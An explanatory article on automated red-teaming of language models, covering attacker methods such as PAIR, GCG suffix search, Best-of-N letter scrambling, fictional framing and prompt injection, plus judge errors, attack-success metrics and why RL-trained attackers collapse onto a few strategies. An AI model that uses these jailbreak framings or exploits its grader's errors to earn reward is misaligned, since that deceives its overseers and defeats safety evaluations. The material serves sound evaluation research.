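# Failure modes of automated red-teaming generators and LLM-based judges

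## How do automated attackers and judges work, and where can errors enter?

Red teaming means testing a system by deliberately trying to make it misbehave. For a language model, this usually means trying to get a harmful answer, such as abuse, instructions for a crime or a leak of private data. People used to write the test questions by hand, which is slow and expensive. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used models both to write the questions and to judge the replies. One language model wrote half a million questions for a chatbot built on Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. A smaller model, trained to recognise offensive text, then marked 18,444 of the replies (3.7%) as offensive. That count depended on the classifier, and Perez and colleagues warned that a flawed classifier could raise many false alarms or, worse,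 miss whole kinds of failure.

Developers now run the same arrangement on a much larger scale. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacking model that OpenAI trained with as much compute as some of its largest reinforcement-learning runs and then used in training GPT-5.6. Anthropic has included Petri, an open-source tool in which one model stages scenarios and another grades the transcripts, in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Petri began as a way to find bad behaviour, but *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) notes that researchers have since extended it to measure how often the behaviour occurs, which requires more accurate grading than finding examples does.

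### One test, from request to success rate

The model under test is the target. The attacker is the model or search procedure that writes the test prompts, and the judge is the model that decides whether the target's answer counts as harmful.

A test starts from a harmful request, such as the mild example of writing a fake customer review that accuses a local restaurant of food poisoning. If the target refuses the plain request, the attacker keeps the goal and changes the wording, perhaps by asking for a short story about a jealous rival who posts such a review. The attack's strategy is then storytelling. The target might reply with a story that quotes the whole review, or with one in which the rival decides not to post one. The judge reads the request and the answer and decides whether the attack succeeded. The share of successes across many such tests is the attack success rate (ASR).

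Errors can enter through the list of harmful requests, before the attacker writes anything. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, inspected a published list of 160 supposedly harmful requests and found that one asked how to use adult dating apps successfully. Of the ten requests on political activities, only one clearly broke the OpenAI policy that the list was meant to reflect. A target that answers such questions looks less safe than it is. The target's settings can also affect the results. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, a widely used collection of 510 harmful requests with its own judge, found that changing only the permitted length of the answer could change the attack success rate (ASR) by up to 30% when the scoring relied on matching phrases.

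### Four kinds of attacker

The simplest attacker to picture is a chat model instructed to break another chat model. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) describes a version called PAIR. The attacker writes a prompt, the target answers, and a judge scores the exchange. If the attempt fails, the prompt, answer and score go back to the attacker, which writes a new prompt based on the history so far. Chao and colleagues usually ran 30 of these conversations in parallel, each up to three rounds long, so one request could take up to 90 attempts.

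*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an attack that involves no conversation. GCG leaves the harmful request unchanged and adds a string of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads) after it. It searches for a string that makes the target likely to begin its answer with an agreeable phrase such as "Sure, here is". At each step, it uses gradients to estimate how each possible token swap would change that likelihood and makes a shortlist. It then tests a batch of swaps and keeps the best. The search needs the weights of at least one model, but the finished string often works on other models too.

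In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) repeatedly scrambled letters and randomly changed capitals in a request, resending it until a judge reported a harmful answer or the budget ran out. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a harmful answer to 0.6% of the requests when each was sent once, unaltered, and to 78% with up to 10,000 altered copies of each.

Reinforcement learning changes the attacker itself. The attacker writes a prompt, the target answers, and the judge's score becomes a reward. Training then adjusts the attacker's weights so that prompts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, write the usual goal as maximising the average of

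R(y) − β · KL(π, π_ref)

where R(y) scores how harmful the answer y is, π is the attacker and π_ref is the model it started from. The KL term measures how far the two have drifted apart, and β sets the penalty for drifting, which keeps the prompts close to natural language. Nothing in the formula rewards a new attack over a repeat of an old one.

GPT-Red belongs to this last group, with additions. It mainly uses prompt injection, planting instructions in a web page or file that the target reads while doing a task for someone else. The attacker can test drafts on the target before submitting one. A population of targets trains alongside it, and they earn reward for resisting the attack and finishing the original task. An attack that breaks the rules of the scenario earns no reward.

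### What a judge does, and how to measure its errors

Early studies often searched each answer for refusal phrases instead of using a model as judge, and counted the attack as a success if they found none. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) shows that this method can greatly overstate success. When the researchers translated requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, phrase matching gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 96.0%, while a Qwen3 model with detailed grading instructions gave 2.7%. The researchers read 50 of the answers from one target and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

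*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) divides the judges that have largely replaced phrase matching into classifiers trained for the task, such as the HarmBench classifier or Llama Guard, and general chat models that are given grading instructions. General models are easy to set up and adapt, since changing the definition of harm only requires rewording the instructions.

Either kind can be wrong in two ways. The table gives invented counts for 200 answers that both a judge and a careful human have labelled.

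| | Judge: harmful | Judge: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really harmful | 30 (true positives) | 10 (false negatives) | 40 |
| Really harmless | 20 (false positives) | 140 (true negatives) | 160 |
| Total | 50 | 150 | 200 |

Precision is the share of the judge's "harmful" verdicts that are correct, here 30 out of 50, or 60%. Recall is the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, here 30 out of 40, or 75%. The reported attack success rate (ASR) is 50 out of 200, or 25%, while the real rate is 40 out of 200, or 20%. The two rates differ by only five percentage points because the judge's 10 misses offset half of its 20 false alarms.

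Real judges differ on both measures, especially recall. Gao ran four of them on 596 answers that people had labelled. The HarmBench classifier had a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974. Three small general models had precision between 0.81 and 0.94, but their recall ranged from 0.65 down to 0.06, so the worst missed about 94% of the harmful answers. Gao had not tuned the grading instructions, and better wording might have helped.

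Chouldechova and colleagues give the formula that links these errors to the success rate when each request gets one attempt. If the real rate is α, the expected ASR is

recall × α + false positive rate × (1 − α)

where the false positive rate is the share of harmless answers that the judge calls harmful. In the table it is 20 out of 160, or 12.5%, and the formula returns 0.75 × 0.20 + 0.125 × 0.80 = 0.25, as it should. A judge's recall and false positive rate can change from one target to the next, and then equally safe targets get different scores. In an example that Chouldechova and colleagues work out, two targets both give harmful answers half the time and the judge is right on 80% of the answers from each. One target still comes out at 46% and the other at 60%.

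### Three success rates from the same answers

Suppose the 200 answers came from ten attempts at each of 20 requests. Suppose the 50 "harmful" verdicts were spread unevenly, with eight on each of four requests, two on each of six, one on each of another six, and none on the remaining four.

The ASR is still 25% per attempt, but it is 80% per request, because 16 of the 20 requests have at least one success among their ten attempts. The 80% is ASR@10, since ASR@k counts a request as broken if any of k attempts succeeds. ASR@3, averaged over every choice of three attempts from the ten, is 45%. Researchers use the name ASR for all of these measures. Mazeika and colleagues divide the number of successful test prompts by the total number of test prompts, whereas Wallace and colleagues count a scenario as broken if at least one attack on it works.

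An attacker's chance of success depends heavily on the number of attempts. If each attempt has the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With a 1% chance and 90 attempts, PAIR's usual maximum, Nguyen and colleagues get about 60%. Real requests differ in difficulty, so the overall success rate rises more slowly with additional attempts. In the invented data it reaches 80% after ten attempts, whereas the formula would predict 94% if every request had the same 25% chance. To account for this, *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) lets the chance vary from request to request, following a beta distribution. The share of requests still unbroken after N attempts then shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−α), where α is a parameter of the distribution that is small when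 attacks on many requests almost never succeed.

Published comparisons have mixed these rates up. Chouldechova and colleagues examined one in which a method called Generation Exploitation scored 89% against Llama 2 and GCG scored 31%. The Generation Exploitation score came from sampling 392 answers per request and picking the highest-scoring one, while the GCG score came from a single answer per request. Chouldechova and colleagues also sampled 50 answers to each plain request, with no attack, using a setting that made the model's output very random. For 83% of the requests, at least one of the 50 answers counted as a success. The best of 17 published attacks on the same model had scored 88%, under a somewhat different judge.

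More attempts also give the judge more chances to flag a harmless answer by mistake, which inflates the attack's success rate, as Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*. If a judge has a false positive rate of just 1% and its errors are independent, it would record a harmful answer on about 60% of requests after 90 attempts at each, even if the target never gave one. Hughes and colleagues guarded against this by reading every flagged answer themselves. Even a prompt that does succeed may rarely do so again. When they resent a successful Best-of-N prompt, it drew a harmful answer only about 20% of the time.

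### Judges that score and judges that steer

A judge may only score the finished results, or its verdicts may also steer the attacker during the search. GCG searches for prompts that make an agreeable opening to the target model's response more likely, and it uses no judge during the search. A bad judge can therefore miscount GCG's successes, but it cannot steer the search towards prompts it misjudges. In Best-of-N, the verdict decides when to stop, so false positives accumulate even though the verdicts don't influence which prompts are tried. In PAIR, a failing score shapes the next prompt. In reinforcement learning, the score changes the attacker's weights, so one wrongly rewarded answer makes similar prompts more likely on every later request.

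*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger et al., 2026) sorts attacks in much the same way, but lists PAIR among those that run independently of the judge. That is hard to reconcile with the published algorithm, which returns the judge's score to the attacker after each failure. PAIR is better described as lightly steered by the judge, because a yes-or-no score over three rounds gives the attacker far less to learn from than a long training run.

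Choosing a judge is harder when its scores also steer the attacker's search. Chao and colleagues compared six candidate judges with the majority vote of three experts on 100 exchanges. GPT-4 agreed with the experts most often, at 88%, but called 16% of the harmless answers harmful. They chose Llama Guard, which called only 7% of the harmless answers harmful but missed 47% of the harmful ones. That is a cautious choice for a final score because it counts fewer failed attacks as successes, but during the search, each miss steers the attacker away from a prompt that worked.

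The same judge often both guides the attack and scores the final result, as Llama Guard did for PAIR. Mazeika and colleagues found that several earlier studies scored attacks on the same measure the attacks had optimised, and recommended using a separate classifier for the final evaluation. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) did this, using GPT-4.1 to supply rewards during training and the HarmBench classifier to score the trained attacker. Using separate judges protects the result only to the extent that they make different mistakes.

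Errors can enter at several points in the loop. Training can narrow the attacker's output to a few similar attacks (diversity collapse), so that the success rate covers only a small part of what could go wrong. The judge's false positives and false negatives distort the count of successful attacks, for example when it mistakes a fluent but useless answer for a dangerous one. If the judge and the target are the same model, the judge may show self-preference, rating its own answers better than their quality warrants. If they are related models, it may show family preference. Feeding verdicts back to the attacker can lead to judge exploitation, in which the attacker gains success verdicts through the judge's errors rather than through real harm.

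## How can one tell whether a set of attacks is varied?

Attack success rate (ASR) counts a repeated attack as much as a new one, so an attacker that sends one working prompt a hundred times can reach 100%. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) measured both the success and the diversity of attacks on GPT-4 Turbo. An attacker trained mainly to obtain verdicts of "harmful" from a moderation classifier succeeded 96% of the time, with a diversity score of only 0.02. Before that training, the same model, given one example, succeeded 1% of the time and had a diversity score of 0.24.

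Attacks can vary in their request (what they ask for) or their strategy (how they ask for it). An attacker that asks for a fake restaurant review as a short story, then as a translation exercise, then as a hypothetical varies only the strategy. If it instead asks for a fake review, a phishing email and a forged reference, each as a short story, only the request varies. Beutel and colleagues saw this in their own results, where attacks with quite different aims all asked for a response in the form of a satirical opinion column.

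A long list of requests can still be narrow. AdvBench, which Zou and colleagues published with GCG, has about 500 harmful requests. *Exploring Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs through Intent Concealment and Diversion* (2025) counts 24 about making a bomb, and *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) puts the number at several dozen. A target that refuses one of these will probably refuse most of the others, so the extra requests add little information. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, reports that 162 of its own 200 harmful questions remained after removing those whose text overlapped with another's by at least 80%. A margin of error that assumes 200 independent questions is therefore too narrow and should be √(200/162), or about 1.11, times as wide.

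### Word overlap

The oldest measures of variety compare wording. Self-BLEU compares each text in a set with the others and scores how many words, or short runs of words, they share. A high score means repetition, so researchers often report 1 minus Self-BLEU as a diversity score. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) still uses this as its main measure so that its results can be compared with earlier red-teaming work, and it counts only single words. Two related measures are self-repetition, which counts runs of four words that recur in other texts, and the compression ratio, which measures how much a program such as gzip shrinks the texts. Repetitive text shrinks more.

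All of these measures take little compute and are good at catching copied text, but text length affects them all to different degrees. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) compares them on news summaries from six models and finds that longer texts tend to look more repetitive, so scores from texts of different lengths are not comparable.

The bigger problem is that attacks can differ in wording but share the same idea. In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, Tevet and Berant (2020) asked crowd workers to write five different responses to a prompt, then to pick one and reword it five times. For instance, "Not much" and "It was pretty dull" have no words in common but give the same answer to the question of what someone had missed in the first 20 minutes. A useful measure should distinguish sets of different responses from sets of rewordings,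 and guessing would be right half the time. The share of distinct word sequences, with the best possible cutoff, sorted 67% to 77% of the sets correctly, depending on the task. Both kinds of set scored near the maximum on this measure. A measure based on sentence embeddings sorted 79% to 90% correctly, and human raters sorted 81% to 95% correctly.

Word-based measures can also give nonsense a high score for variety. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) reports that these measures became unreliable on shuffled or nonsensical sentences, while the best embedding-based measures stayed at around 70% accuracy or better. This matters for red teaming because some attacks include scrambled text.

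### Embeddings mostly register the request

An embedding is a list of numbers, often a thousand or more, that a model computes from a text. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If each list is pictured as an arrow, cosine similarity measures how closely two arrows line up. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Cosine distance is 1 minus the similarity, and its average over all pairs of texts gives the spread of the set.

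Embeddings represent content more than wording, but much of an attack's content is the harmful request itself. *CoFiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how large a share by combining 50 AdvBench requests with five strategies from one published catalogue (Déjà Vu) and nine from another (PAP). DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote the attacks. The table gives the average similarity between pairs of attacks, measured with two embedding models.

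| Catalogue | Embedding model | Same request, same strategy | Same request, different strategy | Different request, same strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Déjà Vu | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.717 | 0.649 | 0.347 |
| Déjà Vu | text-embedding-3-large | 0.684 | 0.595 | 0.401 |
| PAP | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.705 | 0.607 | 0.392 |
| PAP | text-embedding-3-large | 0.682 | 0.553 | 0.388 |

In the first row, changing the strategy lowers the similarity by 0.068, while changing the request lowers it by 0.370, more than five times as much. Even in the last row, where strategy matters most, the request matters more than twice as much. An attacker that puts 50 different requests into a single template will therefore look varied on a plain embedding measure.

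One remedy is to compare only attacks that pursue the same request. This shows whether the attacker varies its attempts at one goal, but an attacker that used the same five templates on every request would still score well.

Another approach is to remove the request from the embeddings before measuring variety. Suppose each embedding has two numbers, the first representing the request and the second the style. Two attacks on the same request have embeddings (4, 1) and (4, −1). Their cosine similarity is 15/17, or 0.88, because the shared 4 outweighs the difference in style. With the first number removed, they point in opposite directions. In real embeddings, no single number is reserved for the request, so Beutel and colleagues estimated the relevant directions from the embeddings of the attack goals and subtracted each attack's component along them. Song and colleagues used a method called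 LEACE, which adjusts the embeddings so that no linear predictor can identify an attack's request from them.

The correction can greatly change how varied an attacker's attacks appear. Song and colleagues applied it to ten attackers. When they compared attacks across all AdvBench requests, the attacker ADV-LLM had a spread of 0.305 and another, SEMA, had 0.338, on a scale that halves the cosine distance. With the request removed, SEMA's spread fell to 0.174 and ADV-LLM's to 0.004.

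The correction may leave nonlinear traces of the request, as Song and colleagues note. It can also remove some of the difference between strategies. If an attacker always uses role play for fraud and hypotheticals for theft, the strategy helps to identify the request, so part of the difference between role play and hypotheticals is removed too. Corrected and uncorrected scores are not comparable, because removing what attacks have in common can push them further apart, as in the toy case.

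### Counting strategies and near-duplicates

Sorting attacks by named strategy is a way to measure variety without embeddings, at least in principle. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025) argue in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* that prompts far apart in wording or embedding are not necessarily different attacks. They sort attacks into a grid of 14 kinds of harm by 11 styles, such as slang, role play and emotional manipulation. Coverage is the share of the 154 cells that contain an attack. This counts a cell even if its best attack is weak, so they also add up the judge's scores for the best attack in each cell.

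Coverage ignores how evenly the attacker uses its strategies, since one role-play attack fills a cell as well as a thousand do. The effective number of strategies, 2^H, accounts for this. H is the entropy, the sum of −p log₂ p over all strategies, where p is the share of attacks that use a given strategy. Four strategies used equally give 4. If one of the four accounts for 97% of attacks and the others for 1% each, the result is about 1.2. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) applies this measure to about 250 attacks from each of two attackers, with GPT-4o assigning each attack to one of 35 tactics. The effective number of tactics was 4.6 for the attacker trained alongside its target and 1.9 for the one trained alone.

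The number of strategies found in a set of attacks depends on how many attacks it contains and on the catalogue used to classify them. An attacker with more successes has had more chances to show a rare strategy, so Song and colleagues compared attackers at equal numbers of successful attacks, averaging over 80 random orderings. They also counted the distinct strategies within each conversation, using catalogues of different sizes. With a catalogue of 397 strategies, their own attacker averaged 3.07 per conversation, compared with 2.91 for another attacker, TROJail. When they merged the catalogue into 30 groups, TROJail led by 2.21 to 2.07.

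The labels usually come from a model as well, and attacks with the same strategy label can still be quite repetitive. Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, describes a training run in which the mix of strategies became more even, which would look like an improvement to someone counting strategies. Over the same period, attacks with the same strategy and request became more alike, and the average distance between them fell from 0.208 to 0.130.

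A near-duplicate rate is the share of attacks that are almost identical to another in the set, and it depends on the similarity cutoff. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), a study of three trained attackers, set the cutoff at a cosine similarity of 0.95. Training raised the near-duplicate rate from 0–4.5% to 13–21%. Most attacks still counted as distinct, although the average distance between attacks on the same request had fallen by more than a third. Paraphrases that reuse a template can fall below the cutoff and so go uncounted.

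*PHANTOM* (2026), a collection of nearly 30,000 attacks on models that read both text and images, reports rates at several similarity cutoffs, which makes the choice of cutoff less arbitrary. It leaves out attacks that hide the harmful request in the image and share one text template, because their texts are close to 100% similar and text similarity is a poor measure of how much the images vary.

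### Attack diversity retention

To follow a single attacker through training, Tava compares its spread with its own starting point. For each request b, let d_b(0) be the average cosine distance between the untrained attacker's attacks on that request, and d_b(u) the same average after u training updates. Attack diversity retention (ADR) is

ADR(u) = Σ d_b(u) / Σ d_b(0)

where both sums run over the same requests. A value of 1 means that the attacker has kept its original spread, and a value above 1 means that the spread has grown.

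Suppose an attacker writes three attacks on each of two requests. Before training, the three distances on the first request are 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30, averaging 0.25, and those on the second average 0.15. After training, the averages are 0.10 and 0.14. The ADR is (0.10 + 0.14) / (0.25 + 0.15), or 0.60. The ADR does not show that nearly all of the drop in distance is on the first request.

Tava's studies used eight attacks on each of 26 AdvBench requests, which gives 28 pairs of attacks per request. In one run of the first study, the average distance fell from 0.221 to 0.143, an ADR of 0.64 when computed from the unrounded distances. Tava uses an ADR of 0.75, a loss of a quarter of the spread, as the threshold for calling an attacker narrowed, but describes it as a convention.

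ADR compares only attacks on the same request, so a varied list of requests cannot inflate it. But it measures variety relative to the same attacker before training, so an attacker whose attacks were already similar can keep an ADR of 1. Comparing two attackers therefore also requires the actual distances between each one's attacks.

ADR can differ widely between attackers with almost the same success rate. After 12 updates in Tava's second study, one attacker had broken 96% of the requests within eight attempts with an ADR of 0.891, while another had broken 100% with an ADR of 0.496. Four updates earlier, the first attacker had already broken 92% with an ADR of 1.105, so its success had risen before its attacks narrowed.

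#### Does attack length explain the fall?

Longer attacks could account for a fall in ADR. In the first study, longer attacks were closer together even before training. Across the three runs, average distances ranged from 0.239 to 0.261 for the shortest third of pairs and from 0.196 to 0.208 for the longest third. Trained attackers also wrote longer attacks. In the second study, Tava therefore compared pairs of similar length and gave each length band a fixed weight. The table shows the three runs after 24 updates. The untrained attacker's attacks averaged 221 characters.

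| Run | Average length (characters) | ADR | Length-adjusted ADR (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target trained alongside the attacker | 311 | 0.552 | 0.68 (0.54–0.83) |
| Target fixed | 418 | 0.519 | 0.57 (0.50–0.66) |
| Target trained alongside, attacker's learning rate halved | 367 | 0.705 | 0.84 (0.70–0.96) |

The adjustment removes about half of the fall in the third run but only about a tenth in the second, where the attacks had grown most. All three intervals stay below 1, so length alone probably does not explain the fall. The adjusted values are rough, because most pairs fell into the longest band. Length can also make attacks look more varied than they are. Beutel and colleagues found that an attacker could raise its diversity score by adding arbitrary text, so they penalised long attacks.

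#### Why did the wording measure stay flat?

Tava also measured how many three-word sequences the attacks on each request had in common. The resulting distance started at 0.95, close to its maximum of 1, and stayed within 0.98 to 1.04 times that value in every run. But in the run where the target trained alongside the attacker at the full learning rate, 83% to 88% of the training attacks in the last four rounds began with the same four words.

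A set of attacks can score as varied even when many of them open with the same words. An attack of 55 words contains 53 three-word sequences. If two such attacks share only their first four words, they have two of 104 distinct sequences in common, so their distance is still 0.98. This repetition barely changes an average over all the wording, but it shows up in a count of how many attacks use the most common opening.

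### Matching the measure to the question

No single score covers both the request and the strategy, and the choice of measure depends on which kind of repetition is the worry.

| Question | Suitable measure | What can still go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Does the list repeat the same requests? | Near-duplicate rate, plus a count of topics | Rewordings below the cutoff |
| Does the attacker copy its own text? | Shared word sequences, plus the share of the most common opening | One idea in many wordings |
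| Does it vary its attempts at one request? | Embedding distance within each request, or ADR during training, both checked for length | Templates that recur across requests |
| Does it reuse templates across requests? | Embedding distance with the request removed | Strategies tied to particular requests |
| How many techniques does it use? | Effective number of strategies, at equal numbers of successes | Near-copies within one strategy |

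Reading a sample of the attacks is still a useful check on all of these measures. When Beutel and colleagues tested Hong and colleagues' curiosity-driven method, its diversity score was four times as high as that of plain reinforcement learning (0.08 against 0.02), but its attacks looked fairly uniform to a human reader. Tevet and Berant's raters were better than every automatic measure at recognising varied content, but they needed small sets and careful instructions. In pilot tests, people struggled to judge more than ten texts at once and gave varied but badly written sets low marks for diversity.

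## Why do trained attackers settle on a few attacks?

Researchers ran into this narrowing as soon as they began training attackers with reinforcement learning. Perez and colleagues expected it, so they penalised their question-generating model for drifting from its starting version, and tried three strengths of penalty. With the weakest penalty, more than 40% of the trained model's questions drew an offensive reply, compared with 3.7% of the untrained model's. But 78% of the trained model's questions contained the word "invisible", in variations on asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. With the strongest penalty, the questions were about as varied and effective as those paid people had written.

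Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, gave their attacker an extra reward for prompts that differed from one another, then trained it again without that reward. About 31% of the replies from the target, GPT-2-xl, were toxic when the attacker was trained with the diversity reward. Without it, the prompts consisted almost entirely of the words "would" and "you", and none drew a toxic reply. In a second experiment, which aimed to draw false statements from a version of GPT-3, the attacker trained without the diversity reward wrote exactly the same prompt in 61 of 100 samples.

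The "invisible" questions seem to have spread because they worked and training rewarded them. The "would you" prompts did not work, so they may have come from a breakdown in training or from an error the attacker found in the classifier that supplied its reward.

Neither group used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind many recent attackers, so the problem also occurs with other algorithms. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that trained models in several domains settle on a few options even when many others earn almost the same reward. The arithmetic behind the problem is easy to follow in GRPO, however.

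### What GRPO rewards

In GRPO, the attacker writes a group of attacks on the same request and the judge scores each one. Training then depends on each attack's advantage, which compares its reward with the rest of the group:

A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes attacks with a positive advantage more likely and attacks with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a group has 16 attacks, and each attack's reward is 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. If only one succeeds, the mean reward is 1/16, or 0.0625, and the standard deviation is 0.242, so the successful attack's advantage is (1 − 0.0625) / 0.242, or +3.87. If eight succeed, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, and each successful attack's advantage is +1.

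| Successes among 16 attacks | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | – |

A lone success therefore counts for almost four times as much as each of eight successes. This matters most early in training, when few attacks work and one lucky success can strongly influence what the attacker writes next.

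The advantage depends only on how many attacks in the group succeeded. Eight successful attacks get +1 each whether they all open with the same sentence or use eight different strategies.

Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, show that this is enough to make a model concentrate on one option even when several work equally well. They study mathematical reasoning, where the options are different correct solutions, but the same argument applies to attacks. Suppose two strategies always succeed, and the attacker uses one of them 40% of the time and the other 20%. A group of 16 will contain about 6.4 attacks of the common kind and 3.2 of the rarer kind. Every success in the group has the same advantage, so the common strategy gets twice as much reinforcement in total. Lochab and colleagues put the expected change in the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities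 at

η · A⁺ · K · (π₁ − π₂)

where η is the learning rate (how far each update moves the model), A⁺ is the advantage of a success, K is the group size, and π₁ and π₂ are the two probabilities. The wider the gap, the faster it grows. Rare strategies eventually drop out of the samples altogether. One that the attacker uses 1% of the time appears in only about 15% of groups of 16. In the other groups it earns nothing, and it loses ground as other strategies become more likely.

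Lochab and colleagues confirmed this in a small simulation with three correct answers. The answer that was most likely at the start ended up with most of the probability. When all three started out equally likely, chance differences in the early samples determined which one became dominant. The simulation is much simpler than a language model, where reinforcing one strategy also changes the probability of others with similar wording. Their analysis also leaves out the KL penalty, the term that keeps a model close to its starting point.

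### How a small edge grows

Strategies rarely work equally well, and a modest difference in success can speed up the takeover. A toy calculation gives a sense of the pace. Suppose one strategy succeeds 62% of the time and all the others succeed 52% of the time, and that after each round of training a strategy's share of the attacks grows in proportion to its success. If the better strategy starts with 10% of the attacks, its share after one round is

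0.10 × 0.62 / (0.10 × 0.62 + 0.90 × 0.52) = 0.117

Each round multiplies the odds of seeing that strategy by 62/52, or about 1.19. Raising its probability from 10% to 90% takes about 25 rounds, because the odds must increase 81-fold, from 1:9 to 9:1.

The two success rates come from late in one of the training runs described below. They are the rates for attacks with the most common opening and for all other attacks. Earlier in that run the rates were 35% and 21%, and at that larger ratio the same climb would take only about nine rounds. These figures are only a rough guide, because the toy model ignores the KL penalty and GRPO does not increase shares in exact proportion to success.

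Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive a general rule that covers the toy case. It is the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes a trait. For any fixed property of a model's outputs, the change in its average level after an update is

Cov(ω, s)

the covariance between s, how strongly an output shows the property, and ω, the factor by which the update changes that output's probability. In the toy calculation, s is 1 for attacks that use the better strategy and 0 for the rest. The covariance in the first round is 0.017, which matches the rise from 10% to 11.7%.

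A property can spread in this way without causing success. Soubki and colleagues trained a small model on multiple-choice arithmetic, with a hint in each question, and rewarded it only for correct answers. When the training hints were right at least half the time, the trained model followed almost every wrong hint in a separate test. A stock opening could likewise spread through an attacker's output just because it often appears in attacks that work. The popularity of the word "invisible" is therefore weak evidence that the word itself provoked the offensive replies.

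*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) argues that the KL penalty does not stop a model from settling on one of several high-reward outputs. The results of Perez and colleagues are compatible with this. Questions written under their strongest penalty stayed varied but drew fewer offensive replies than those written under the weakest.

### Thrillers and crime novels

Bullwinkel and colleagues found that GRPO tends to collapse the variety of an attacker's strategies. In the case they examined most closely, they trained Qwen2.5-14B, an open model, for 200 steps against GPT-4.1, in groups of eight attacks. It then wrote eight attacks for each of a set of AdvBench requests it had not trained on, and reached an attack success rate (ASR) of 84%. Nearly all the attacks that the researchers sampled and read presented the request as material for a thriller or crime novel. An attacker like this would ask for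 the fake restaurant review as research for a novel about a ruined chef, and for a phishing email as research for a novel about a hacker.

Bullwinkel and colleagues attribute the collapse to the reward, which strengthens any framing that reliably works and doesn't encourage the attacker to try others. Two methods of keeping the attacker's word choices more random did not solve the problem.

It is hard to tell from this experiment how much the training reduced the variety of attacks, because the diversity scores compare trained attackers only with one another and not with an untrained one. Attackers were also rewarded in part for following the strategy in their instructions, so the instructions may account for some of the sameness.

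Attackers that write prompt injections also tend to settle on a few attacks. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, examined two GRPO-trained attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, and found that both kept rediscovering similar strategies. Once an attacker finds one way to override the user's instructions, such as claiming that the user's task is already complete, it tends to reuse that strategy with different wording.

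### Three runs with a success-only reward

Tava tried to reproduce the collapse with a simpler reward. The attacker was again Qwen2.5-14B, the target was Microsoft's small Phi-4-mini model, and the HarmBench classifier was the judge. A successful attack earned 1 and a failed one earned 0, with no reward for style or novelty. The attacker's instructions contained the harmful request and described the setting as an authorised safety test, but suggested no strategies.

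Before each update, the attacker wrote 16 attacks on each of 96 AdvBench requests. After every two attacker updates, the target trained to prefer a short refusal over the harmful answers that recent attacks had drawn from it. It also trained on harmless requests so it wouldn't learn to refuse everything. Tava added several safeguards against unstable training, such as capping the number of attacks used in each update and starting each update gradually.

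Tava ran this procedure three times with different random seeds, with 24 attacker updates and 12 target updates in each run. The table shows attack diversity retention (ADR), the spread of the attacks on each request relative to the untrained attacker's. The last column shows how often the first attack on a request succeeded against the untrained target.

| Run | ADR after 8 updates | ADR after 16 updates | ADR after 24 updates (95% interval) | First-attack success, before and after training |
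|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 0.67 | 0.63 (0.57–0.70) | 4%, 85% |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.61 (0.54–0.68) | 0%, 58% |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.63 (0.57–0.70) | 0%, 77% |

Before training, Tava decided to count an attacker as narrowed only if its whole 95% interval lay below 0.75 and its attacks had become more successful. No run met this standard after 8 or 16 updates, though run 1 missed it by only 0.004 after 16. All three runs met it after 24.

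ADR fell unevenly. In run 1, it rose to 1.41 after the first update, and in run 2 it reached 1.66 after the second. ADR in run 1 also rose from 0.66 to 0.83 between updates 16 and 18 before falling again. Someone who measured ADR only once, early in training, could therefore have concluded that the attacker was becoming more varied.

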